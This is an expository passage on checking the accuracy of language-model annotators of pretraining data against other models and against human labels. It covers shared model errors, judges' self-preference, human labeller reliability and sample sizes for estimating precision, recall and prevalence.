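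### What agreement with the teacher says about agreement with people

Suppose a teacher model labels documents yes or no and matches people's labels on 85% of them. Its student matches the teacher on 94.6%, the figure for GC-Cascade in the previous section. How often does the student match people?

Out of 10,000 documents, the teacher's label matches the human label on 8,500 and differs on 1,500. The student's label differs from the teacher's on 540. Because there are only two possible labels, each of these 540 differences creates an error if the teacher matched the human label and corrects one if it didn't.

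| Where the student departs from the teacher | Errors created | Errors corrected | Student matches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the teacher is right | 540 | 0 | 7,960 (79.6%) |
| Independently of the teacher's errors | 459 | 81 | 8,122 (81.2%) |
| Only where the teacher is wrong | 0 | 540 | 9,040 (90.4%) |

In the middle row, 15% of the 540 departures, or 81, fall on documents that the teacher got wrong. In general, if the teacher matches people at rate a and the student matches the teacher at rate b, the student matches people at a rate between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. With independent errors, the rate is

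ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The student does better than the teacher only if it corrects a mistake in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. That is plausible when the teacher's mistakes are random, but a student tends to copy consistent mistakes, which moves the result towards 79.6%.

The student's 94.6% agreement with the teacher is not enough to work out how often it agrees with people. If the teacher matched people on only 70% of documents, the student would match them on about 68%, assuming independent errors. Even a perfect copy of that teacher would match people on only 70%.

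With more than two possible labels, the classifier can depart from a wrong label and still choose another wrong one. In the independent case, its agreement with people is therefore between 80.4%, if no departure is a correction, and 81.2%, if every departure from a wrong label is.

For rare properties, recall is a better measure to combine than overall agreement. GPT-4o found 79% of the pages that specialists labelled toxic, and HarmFormer found 81% of those that GPT-4o labelled toxic. If HarmFormer also finds 81% of the pages that both GPT-4o and the specialists labelled toxic, it finds 0.79 × 0.81, or 64%, of the specialists' toxic pages, plus any that GPT-4o missed but HarmFormer catches.

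The same reasoning applies when the reference model is not the teacher, as in the propella-1 test. A developer still needs to know how often the reference model agrees with human labels and how its errors overlap with the student's.

### Errors that models share

Idahl and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that their student model and Gemini 3 Pro may have learned the same biases. High agreement could then hide errors that people would notice. For example, if both models rate confidently written nonsense as good science, each such page counts as a success in the test.

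There is good evidence that models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option exam questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. (A third is a low bar, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would probably share some of these errors too.)

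When these researchers used one model's answers as the reference for another, the measured accuracy was too high for weaker models and too low for stronger ones. An annotator weaker than its reference may therefore appear more accurate than it is.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested models on a task much closer to labelling. They gave Jev, a cheap model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers, and three larger language models the same criteria for texts that people had rated. On all seven sets of texts with ordered ratings, the models agreed with one another more than with people. For replies from AI assistants, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between models and 0.31 between models and people. For essays by learners of English, the averages were 0.38 and 0.18. In the essay set, 36.3% of people's ratings were in the top two levels, compared with under 5% for Jev and for each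 of the three larger models.

They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each set. The larger models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. A developer who had tested Jev against one of these models would have missed nearly all of those errors.

The human ratings were an imperfect standard, however. Most of the models' confident errors that Rao and Callison-Burch could check were on texts whose human raters had disagreed. On four of the six sets with several raters, the models matched the human ratings at least as well as one rater matched the others. The models may have been harsher than people partly because the written criteria left out conventions that the raters knew. If so, a better rubric might help more than a better model.

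Some shared errors can be detected without human labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts the cases in which models contradict themselves in the same way. For example, two models might both answer "yes" when asked whether an article is hostile, and "yes" again when asked whether it is free of hostility. One of those answers must be wrong, so the models share an error. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the shared error rate, but it misses consistent mistakes. If both models wrongly call an article hostile however the question is worded, they don't contradict themselves and the error isn't counted.

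### Do models favour their own output?

Models that judge text often prefer text they wrote or text from a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small student models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students' answers. When GPT-4o and Gemini each compared their own student with the other's, the win rate a judge gave its own student was on average 24% to 28% above the mean of the win rates both judges gave that student. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. It was largest for the smallest students, possibly because they mostly pick up surface features such as formatting.

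A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for not separating bias from differences in quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) controls for quality and still finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favour their own answers. Two older Claude models show almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B rates its own answers too low. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the bias persists when the judge uses a rubric, and that it is stronger when the judge recognises its own output.

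This matters less for propella-1's test because Gemini labelled the documents without seeing the student's labels, and a label such as "high" has no writing style to recognise. The greater risk comes from model-written documents, of which the propella-1 release covers about 78 million. A teacher that overrates text from its own model family would pass that bias on to the student, and a reference model from the same family would probably agree with the inflated labels.

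### Using several unrelated models

Developers can reply that they don't have to rely on one model or one company. *Essential-Web v1.0* checks a teacher and student built on Alibaba's Qwen models against two references, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each annotator gives one or two labels per property, and two annotators count as agreeing if they share any label. The average kappas with the two references on 2,017 random documents are given below.

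| Property | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Education level | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Missing content | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Extraction artifacts | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.74 | 0.71 |

On reasoning depth and technical correctness, the student agrees with the outside references much more than its teacher does, so a test against the teacher alone would have counted many apparent improvements as errors. The table also shows that an average can hide poor performance on one label. Overall, the student seems almost as good as the teacher, but its labels for extraction artifacts (leftover code and similar debris from web pages) are nearly useless.

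Using unrelated models is also a reasonable defence against self-preference and one model's oddities. It helps less with errors that most models make. Suppose three teachers are each wrong on 15% of documents and the developer takes the majority label. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 6.1%. But if all three are wrong on the same 10% of documents and make independent errors on the rest, the majority is wrong on 10.8%. Adding more teachers that share those errors can't bring the error rate below 10%.

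Rao and Callison-Burch's results look more like the second case, because pooling the models' verdicts never did significantly better than the best single model. Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. On the exam questions described above, coming from the same company raised the rate at which two models shared wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points. In a second, larger set of models, it raised the rate by about 7 points, so choosing models from different companies is still worth doing.

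Disagreement between unrelated models is an easy way to find documents that people should read. GPT-4o found no basic value in far more of the story morals than Gemini did, which shows that at least one of them was applying the rubric badly. But a developer who sends people only the disputed documents will miss the errors on which all the models agree, so people also need to read some of the undisputed documents.

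## The view that people must set the standard

A remark is hostile if informed people take it as hostile. Suppose every language model labels some dry local mockery as friendly, while everyone in the town it came from recognises the insult. The models are wrong, but comparing their labels won't reveal the error. A training run probably won't either, because misreading one kind of insult hardly changes a benchmark score. Some developers therefore want the reference labels to come from people who understand the subject and have read the documents.

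The argument is weak for a filter that only has to raise exam scores, because "quality" then needs no particular meaning. It is much stronger when someone relies on what the label means. A developer who says a corpus contains no threats, or who tags a document "hostile", is making a claim about how people would read the text. Human labels can also expose errors that models share, as they did in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests.

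People can't label a whole corpus, or even the half-million documents that a student classifier typically needs for training. In practice, they label a few hundred, and developers use those labels to choose and test the models that label the rest.

### JQL's 511 documents

*Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) describes JQL, a system for finding educational web pages in 35 European languages. To build it, the team first collected human labels for 100 English pages at each FineWeb-Edu score from 0 to 4 and 11 pages with a score of 5. Fifteen people scored these pages, using FineWeb-Edu's prompt as their guidelines. In a pilot, some of them had misunderstood the task despite these guidelines, so the team held a training session before the main round. Three people scored each page independently. The final label was the majority score or, if there was no majority,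 the average.

At least two of the three readers gave the same score on 78.5% of the pages, compared with the 44% expected if they had picked scores at random. The highest and lowest scores were within one point of each other on just over 60% of pages, and three or more points apart on 14%. Ali and colleagues call this a high level of agreement, which slightly overstates it, because two trained readers were at least two points apart on more than a third of the pages. A gap that size can decide whether a page is kept, since FineWeb-Edu discards pages that score 1 and keeps those that score 3. When Ali and colleagues reread the pages with the widest gaps, they concluded that the educational value of those pages was a matter of opinion.

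The researchers then used the human labels to choose teachers. Twelve language models scored every page three times, and the researchers compared each model's ranking of the pages with the human one, using Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones). Model size was a poor predictor of agreement with the human ranking. Gemma-2 did better with 9 billion parameters (0.682) than with 27 billion (0.640), as did Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion (0.645) than with 72 billion (0.626). Without human labels, a developer would probably have picked the larger model both times.

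The researchers chose the best model from each of three families as a teacher, and each teacher scored up to 500,000 documents per language. Each student learns one teacher's scores by training a small network of about a million parameters on top of a shared multilingual embedding model, which the researchers left unchanged. The correlations with the human labels, averaged over the 35 languages, are as follows.

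| Teacher | Teacher and people | Student and people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.699 | 0.720 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.684 | 0.716 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.680 | 0.745 |

Every student agreed with people more closely than its teacher did, which a test against the teacher's labels could not have shown. Ali and colleagues attribute this partly to the embedding model and partly to the students' continuous scores, which can differ between two pages that a teacher would both score 3. The best teacher did not produce the best student, which is a good reason to test the students on human labels before choosing a teacher.

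According to the appendix of *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Gemma ranked pages best when compared with the human labels, but was among the worst at matching their exact scores because it tended to score a point too high. A cutoff score of 3 would therefore keep many more pages with Gemma than with the other two teachers. JQL avoids this problem by keeping a fixed share of the highest-ranked pages.

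JQL's labels did well in training runs too. Ali and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on pages that all three students placed in their top 30%. These models finished 7.2% ahead of models trained on text that FineWeb-2's hand-written rules had selected, although the rules kept more text. (The measure was the probability that a model gave to the correct benchmark answers.)

The human labels cover 35 languages only indirectly, because people read only the English pages. DeepL and GPT-4o translated those pages, and each translation kept the English label. The Bulgarian test therefore shows that a student ranks translated pages much as people ranked the originals, but not how well it judges pages written by Bulgarians or whether Bulgarian readers would agree with the labels.

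### NarraDolma, from one reader to 13 million passages

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to storytelling in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, and had to write most of the definitions themselves. They rated three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, from 1 to 5 on nine features, including focalization, the degree to which the reader sees events through a character's eyes. For pairs of events, they also labelled which came first and whether one caused or enabled the other.

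One of the researchers labelled 400 passages, and two other people relabelled about 120 of them for the nine rated features to measure agreement. Johnson and colleagues used half of the 400 to compare three possible teachers and kept the other half for testing the students. This split is good practice, because the teacher that does best on one set of passages has probably been a little lucky with them. The researchers chose Gemma 4 31B, which was cheap and did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemma labelled 25,000 passages for the rated features and a separate set for the event pairs. The students, two small RoBERTa language models called NarraBERT, learned from these labels and then labelled the roughly 13 million passages that make up the NarraDolma dataset.

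The table gives agreement at each stage, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Feature | Between people | Gemma and people | NarraBERT and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focalization | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Emotion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Conflict | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Change in a character's condition | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Sense of place | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Sensory detail | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
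| Average of all nine | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Gemma's labels match the main labeller's about as well as another person's do, and those of NarraBERT, the student model, match only slightly less well on average. NarraBERT does as well as Gemma on focalization but noticeably worse on sensory detail. Each column comes from a different set of 120 to 200 passages, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. On event pairs, both models do much worse than people. F1 averages about 0.90 between people, 0.78 for Gemma and 0.75 for NarraBERT.

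All these figures depend heavily on one person's reading. The labellers spent several months calibrating their judgements, so they probably agreed more than readers with only the written definitions would. They also saw a short summary of each source document, written by a Llama model instructed to describe only what was explicitly there. NarraBERT can reproduce a trained researcher's reading fairly well, but other readers may see the emotion in a passage differently.

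### Giving experts the confusing cases

Random samples waste expert time when a property is rare. Google's advertising team has this problem with clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of its ads. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a way to find the ads most worth showing to experts.

A language model labels a large set of ads as clickbait or harmless. The system groups similar ads within each label and looks for clickbait groups that overlap harmless ones. From these overlaps, it picks pairs of very similar ads with different labels, since the model is probably wrong about one of them. Experts label these pairs. The system randomly splits the expert labels between fine-tuning the model and testing it, and the cycle repeats.

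Krause and Chang do not assume that each ad has a correct label, because even policy experts have to interpret and debate the rules. They use kappa to measure how well the experts agree with each other and how well the model agrees with the experts. The cycle stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when its agreement with them stops rising. They tried this on two tasks with two sizes of Gemini Nano, a small Google model.

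| Kappa | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The crowd-trained models learned from about 100,000 labels, and the expert-trained ones from about 400 on the easier task and 250 on the harder one. For the larger model, a few hundred careful labels on well-chosen ads worked much better than 100,000 crowd labels. The smaller model did no better with expert labels, though it needed far fewer of them. No model came close to the experts. Student models in pretraining are often even smaller, so better labels may not improve them either.

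These kappas come from difficult cases, about 40% of which were positive, so they don't measure how often the model is right about ordinary ads. The selection method can also miss consistent errors. If the model calls every ad of some new kind harmless, the experts may never see one.

### How much people check in practice

Many projects use far fewer human labels than these. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2026) uses 100 pages to choose a teacher and a prompt for a Romanian corpus. Fifty are Romanian web pages labelled by hand, and the other 50 are translated FineWeb-Edu pages that kept the educational scores from FineWeb-Edu's student. Half of the educational scores in this test therefore come from another model, which favours a teacher that scores like Llama-3-70B, whether or not Romanian readers would agree with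 it.

AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, had people mark 100 Arabic pages as high or low quality and used the majority labels to test three fastText classifiers. On the 50 pages whose text came ready-made from Common Crawl, one classifier had an accuracy of 94% and an F1 of 0. The published scores imply that only three of these pages were high quality and that it missed all three. The classifier the researchers preferred found all three, but also accepted 22 of the 47 low-quality pages. It did much better on the other 50 pages, which had cleaner text, with an F1 of 92%.

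The final Arabic dataset relies on a different classifier, a student trained on educational scores from Qwen2.5-72B. AlOtaibi and colleagues report testing its labels only against the teacher's scores. Human labels would have been especially useful for choosing the language of the teacher's prompt. The teacher gave lower scores when prompted in Arabic than in English. The researchers chose English because the teacher followed English instructions better, but this doesn't show which scores were closer to an Arabic reader's. Negoiță and colleagues, who had some human labels, chose a Romanian prompt.

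Some checks are only meant to catch obvious faults. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell curated text from ordinary web text. They read the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring samples for each classifier, along with the samples whose rank changed most between classifiers. Spam at the top of the ranking would have been easy to spot this way, but samples from the extremes show little about pages near the threshold and don't give an error rate. Even with this check, Turki and colleagues leave open whether the classifiers recognise good writing or merely the formatting of the curated text.

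SafeLM's developers refined their scoring method on 128 random FineWeb pages. This sample was large enough to reveal that Llama models gave high harm scores to harmless pages, but it was a poor way to find missed threats. If 0.3% of FineWeb pages promote hatred or violence, a sample of 128 will contain 0.4 of them on average.

| Project | Documents that people checked | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Krause and Chang | About 650 and 400 ads | Training and testing on two tasks |
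| JQL (Ali and colleagues) | 511 | Choosing teachers and testing students |
| Mendu and colleagues | 491 | Testing the teacher |
| NarraDolma (Johnson and colleagues) | 400 | Choosing a teacher and testing students |
| SafeLM (*Safety Pretraining*) | 128 | Refining the method and choosing a scoring model |
| Romanian corpus (Negoiță and colleagues) | 100, half with machine-made educational scores | Choosing a teacher and prompt |
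| Tahakom (AlOtaibi and colleagues) | 100 | Testing fastText classifiers |
| Cross-lingual classifiers (Turki and colleagues) | Top 25, bottom 25 and the largest rank changes | Looking for obvious faults |
| propella-1 (Idahl and colleagues) | No human test set | People labelled only a few training documents |

Of these projects, only JQL and NarraDolma tested a distilled student model against their own human labels. In most of the others, people helped choose or adjust a model early on, but nobody compared the finished annotator's labels with human labels.

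### Which people, and how reliable are they?

The quality of human labels depends on who gives them. On the harder task, Krause and Chang's crowd workers reached a kappa of only 0.41 with the experts. Google's policy experts are a natural authority on Google's advertising policy, but it is less clear who the experts on hostility are. The people a remark is aimed at may recognise an insult that a professional labeller misses.

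Agreement between labellers can also come from a shared background. JQL's fifteen annotators were colleagues from the researchers' lab, all aged between 20 and 40. Twelve had degrees in computer science or a closely related field, and only one had studied languages. They might all overrate a programming tutorial or undervalue a page about farming, and their agreement would hide the error, just as agreement between models does. JQL's translated test sets carry those judgements into 35 languages.

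People get tired as well. JQL's annotators scored about 100 pages each, which is manageable. Labelling propella-1's whole test set would take one person more than ten working weeks, and their standards would probably drift in that time. A developer can measure the drift by giving annotators some of the same documents again.

Even careful labellers make random mistakes, which limit what a test can show about a student. Suppose each document has a correct yes-or-no label and each reader gets it wrong 10% of the time, independently of everyone else. Two readers then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of documents. If the student's errors are independent too, its measured agreement would be as follows.

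| Student's true error rate | Agreement with one reader | Agreement with the majority of three readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 97% |
| 5% | 86% | 92% |
| 10% | 82% | 88% |

When the test uses a single reader's labels, a perfect student appears to be wrong on a tenth of the documents. Its 90% score is still higher than the 82% agreement between readers, so agreement between people is not a strict upper limit. Krause and Chang treat it as the upper limit for their models, which is reasonable when the models are so far below it. But a student that matches it may still have room to improve, and this is easier to see when the test uses the majority label from several readers.

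Low human agreement makes good and mediocre students hard to tell apart. If each reader is wrong 30% of the time, a perfect student agrees with one reader on 70% of documents, and a student with a 10% error rate agrees on 66%. This four-point gap is half what it would be if readers were wrong 10% of the time, so the developer needs a larger test to detect it.

### Disagreement about values and tone

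This calculation assumes that one label is correct, which is often untrue for values and tone. Two people labelling Russian texts for Schwartz's values agreed only 62% of the time, and some of that disagreement must have been about what the texts meant. Adding more readers corrects careless mistakes, but it doesn't show that a minority interpretation is wrong.

A majority vote is still sensible when the developer needs a single decision and most disagreements are careless mistakes. However, it discards the size of the majority, so a document that six of ten readers find hostile gets the same label as one that all ten find hostile. Averages of ordered scores can also mislead. If three readers give a page 0, 3 and 5, the average is 2.7, although two of them think the page is clearly worse or better than that.

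The developer can instead keep the whole distribution of labels. The student then learns to predict, for example, that 60% of readers would find a document hostile, using the same training loss as for a teacher's uncertain answers. The developer can then remove only the documents that nearly everyone finds hostile, or treat the disputed ones differently. This approach needs more readers per document, because three readers can only produce shares of 0, a third, two thirds or 1.

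Pooling labels from different groups can hide a disagreement between them. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of another find a joke hostile. With equal numbers from each group, the pooled share is 50%, so the joke looks ambiguous even though most people within each group agree about it. Recruiting several groups and keeping their labels separate shows the disagreement. Training a student to predict each group's labels adds little computation, because several small scoring networks can share one embedding model, as they do in JQL.

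Recruiting enough people from each group is the main expense. The developer also has to decide in advance how to handle a document that one group finds hostile and another does not. Removing it or keeping it without a label would apply one group's standard to the whole corpus, but a tag could record both groups' judgements.

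## How many documents people need to check

People can read only a tiny part of a corpus, so a spot-check gives an estimate with a margin of error. The developer has to decide how many documents people should read, and which ones.

Take the earlier example of a student that flags hostile documents, and multiply every count by a million.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 million | 490 million | 670 million |
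| Not flagged | 20 million | 9.31 billion | 9.33 billion |

The student has labelled every document, so the developer knows the totals on the right. People have to read samples to estimate the other numbers.

### Measuring precision

Suppose people read 400 flagged documents, chosen at random, and judge 107 of them hostile, or 27%. The usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

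where p is the share they found and n is the number they read. Here the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so precision is probably between 22% and 31%. (Intervals built this way contain the true value for about 95 samples in 100.) Halving the margin would take 1,600 documents.

The number of documents people need to check hardly depends on the size of the corpus. Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2026), in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, had GPT-5 classify uses of the verb "consider" in historical texts and wanted to know its accuracy to within one percentage point. Their formula required 1,454 human checks for 99,406 lines of text, and would require 1,475 for 10 billion lines.

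### Measuring recall

Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on the hostile documents that the student missed. Only 0.21% of the unflagged documents are hostile, so people would have to read about 4,700 of them to find ten misses. Even that result would be consistent with anywhere from 10 million to 37 million misses in the corpus, which puts recall between 83% and 95%.

A smaller sample can make the student look better than it is. Suppose people read 300 unflagged documents and find nothing hostile. If a share q of the unflagged documents is hostile, the chance of finding none in n documents is (1 − q)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the q that makes this chance 5%:

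(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With a sample of 300 documents, the rule means that up to 1% of the unflagged documents could be hostile. That would be 93 million documents, and recall could be as low as 66%.

In this example, a sample of 300 unflagged documents will contain no hostile ones slightly more than half the time. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that such samples give a "misleading impression of perfect recall". Webber adds that people who test their own systems have an incentive to keep the sample small, since every extra document is another chance to find a miss. Showing that something is very rare takes a very large sample. *FOMO* (2021), a paper on searching documents for lawsuits, calculates that a topic absent from a sample of 100,000 documents could still occur in about one document in 33,000.

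The usual margin of error also works badly for recall. When Webber applied it to the results of a legal search competition, the upper limit for one team's recall was 107%, although the team had missed documents known to be relevant. Webber recommends using what people found in the flagged and unflagged parts to work out how many relevant documents each part could plausibly contain. A computer then draws many plausible pairs of counts, calculates recall for each pair, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the recall values. In simulated legal searches, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time, compared with 86% for the usual method.

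Webber also found that, in a range of cases, the interval for recall was close to its narrowest when about 20% of the documents people read came from the flagged part and 80% from the rest. A developer who also wants a good estimate of precision may need to read more flagged documents.

### Sampling by student score

The student's scores show where its misses are likely to be, so the developer can divide the unflagged documents into bands by score and sample the higher bands more heavily. The example below splits the 9.33 billion unflagged documents into three bands, from which people read 4,000 documents.

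| Band | Documents | Truly hostile | Read | Found hostile | Weight of each document read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 330 million | 12 million | 1,000 | 36 | 330,000 |
| Low | 1 billion | 6 million | 1,000 | 6 | 1 million |
| Lowest | 8 billion | 2 million | 2,000 | 0 | 4 million |

The weight is the number of documents in the band divided by the number people read. Adding up the weights of the missed documents people found gives 36 × 330,000 + 6 × 1 million, or about 18 million misses, so recall is about 91%. Without the weights, finding 42 misses in 4,000 documents would give an estimate of 98 million misses and a recall of 65%.

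This design has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 8 million misses. A plain random sample of 4,000 documents has a margin of 13 million, and matching this design would take a random sample of about 10,500.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this kind of sampling on collections that people had already labelled in full. In tests on people's preferences between AI answers, sampling without score bands raised the average squared error by 7% to 62%. As a starting point, they recommend ten bands, with the number of labels in each proportional to its size. Proportional sampling is sensible for common properties but would barely help here. It would put 86% of the labels in the lowest band and leave the margin at about 13 million.

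The ideal number of labels for a band is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the human labels in it. The table roughly follows this rule, called Neyman allocation. Nobody knows the standard deviations in advance, and guessing them from the machine's confidence can increase the error. Liu and colleagues tried this on systems that answer questions and cite evidence. For one system, the top band's scores were so close to 1 that the rule cut its share from 25 labels to five. People had rejected 23% of the answers in that band, and the squared error rose by 72%. For another system, the same rule halved the error.

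For a rare property, the lowest band is the main danger. The 2,000 documents read from it will probably include no hostile ones, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 12 million misses in the band, six times the true number. If the developer trusted the student and had people read only 300, the limit would be 80 million. Karjus (2026) likewise warns in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* that very small samples from large, low-scoring bands can leave estimates imprecise. If the student has never learned some kind of insult, the documents that contain it will be in this band.

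Small samples give the most precise estimates when the bands are nearly uniform and the developer has good reason to expect this. *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility* estimated the share of useful documents in a collection of US government notices. The researchers read 200 documents, grouped by visible characteristics, and estimated the share at 91% to 93%. A simple random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of almost 4 percentage points either way. The narrow range depended partly on what the researchers expected of each group before they started reading.

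### Documents on which two models disagree

A second model can also help people find the student's misses. Suppose it flags 100 million of the documents that the student left unflagged, and 10 million of these are hostile. People would then find ten misses by reading about 100 of these documents, instead of 4,700 chosen at random from all those the student left unflagged. The other 10 million misses are among the 9.23 billion documents that neither model flagged, at a rate of about one in 900. People still need to sample those documents separately, especially since the two harm annotators for SafeLM mostly missed the same pages.

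*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) develops a more flexible version for rare properties, which selects documents in batches and uses the labels from each batch to choose the next. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) directs human labels to items on which the model is uncertain, while keeping the confidence intervals valid. With any of these methods, every document needs a nonzero chance of selection, and the developer needs to record that chance. Suspicious examples that someone found by searching can help improve the rubric, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

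### Languages, sources and dialects

An overall estimate can hide a group on which the student does badly. If 5% of the flagged documents are in one dialect, a random sample of 400 will include about 20 of them, and the margin of error on that dialect's precision will be 19 points. Reducing the margin to 4 points takes about 400 documents from that dialect, or 4,000 for ten groups. Most developers will have to choose the few groups that matter most, such as dialects whose ordinary expressions the teacher might misclassify as hostile.

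Morin and Marttinen Larsson spread their checks over about 85 combinations of decade and genre. Overall accuracy was 99%, and the lowest accuracy for any combination was 91.3%. Two errors in 23 lines would give that figure, and would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 72% to 99%. Checks this small can suggest which groups need a larger sample, but they can't establish that the student works well on every group.

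### Correcting the flagged share

Sometimes the developer wants to know how much of the corpus is hostile, or whether one source is more hostile than another. The student flags 6.7% of the corpus, which is more than three times the true 2%. If the true share is θ, the flagged share consists of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = recall × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

*Specificity* is the share of harmless documents that the student leaves unflagged, here 95%. Rogan and Gladen solved this equation for θ in 1978, for use with medical screening tests:

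θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With recall at 90%, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%.

The corrected estimate can be very inaccurate when the property is rare. If the developer measures specificity as 94% instead of 95%, the estimate falls from 2% to 0.8%. At 96%, it rises to 3.1%. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 harmless documents, and even then the estimate can vary almost fourfold.

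The result can be negative if the student flags a smaller share of documents than its false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, set negative results to zero. This avoids an impossible answer but biases the estimate upward, because it shrinks some underestimates and leaves overestimates unchanged. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found in simulations that the truncated estimate was too high when prevalence was at most 5% and specificity at most 95%. The hostility example meets both conditions.

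If an annotator flags nothing, there are no flags to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic checker of AI agents that raised no alarms on one batch of conversations. Such a checker misses so many problems that the absence of alarms gave almost no information about how many there were.

Error rates measured on one kind of text may also be wrong for another. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5% on news articles, where the developer measured it, but 8% on forum posts. If 2% of the posts are hostile, the student will flag 9.6% of them, and the corrected estimate will be 5.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a model graded two other models' answers to biology questions, and its error rates differed greatly between the two. Applying one set of error rates to both made the better model look worse, and the interval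 excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting recall + specificity − 1 for each group. This number is the denominator of the correction formula, and the smaller it is, the more an error in the assumed rates distorts the estimate.

One advantage of the correction, however, is that it remains valid when prevalence changes, if recall and specificity stay the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) emphasise this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. A developer could then reuse one careful test on later crawls, as long as new spot-checks confirm that the error rates have not changed.

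### Combining human and machine labels

If people can label a random sample of the corpus itself, there are better ways to use the student's labels. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, takes the machine's average over the whole corpus and subtracts its average error on the documents that people labelled. A later version adds a weight λ:

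estimate = h + λ(F − f)

Here h is the share of the sample that people judged hostile, f is the share of it that the student flagged, and F is the share of the whole corpus that the student flagged. The original method sets λ = 1. With λ = 0, the estimate does not use the student's labels.

Suppose people read 1,000 random documents and judge 22 hostile, while the student flags 71 of the same documents. The human labels alone give an estimate of 2.2%. The student flagged 7.1% of the sample but only 6.7% of the corpus, so the sample probably has a slightly higher share of hostile documents than the corpus. Correcting for the full difference (λ = 1) gives 2.2 + (6.7 − 7.1) = 1.8%. This adjusts too much, because most of the student's flags are false alarms. The best λ here is about 0.27, which gives 2.1%.

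The margins below are calculated with the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), assuming that people label 1,000 randomly chosen documents and that the true share is 2%.

| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| People's labels alone | 0.87 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.60 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 1.37 |
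| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.27 | 0.76 |

Two of the three methods that use the student do worse than ignoring it. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) introduced the weight because inaccurate predictions can make the original method's intervals wider than those from human labels alone. Even with the best weight, 1,000 labels are only as informative as about 1,290 ordinary ones. Score bands use much of the same information. After Liu and colleagues divided their collections into ten bands, the best possible correction of this type reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%, so a developer who already samples by score can usually do without the correction.

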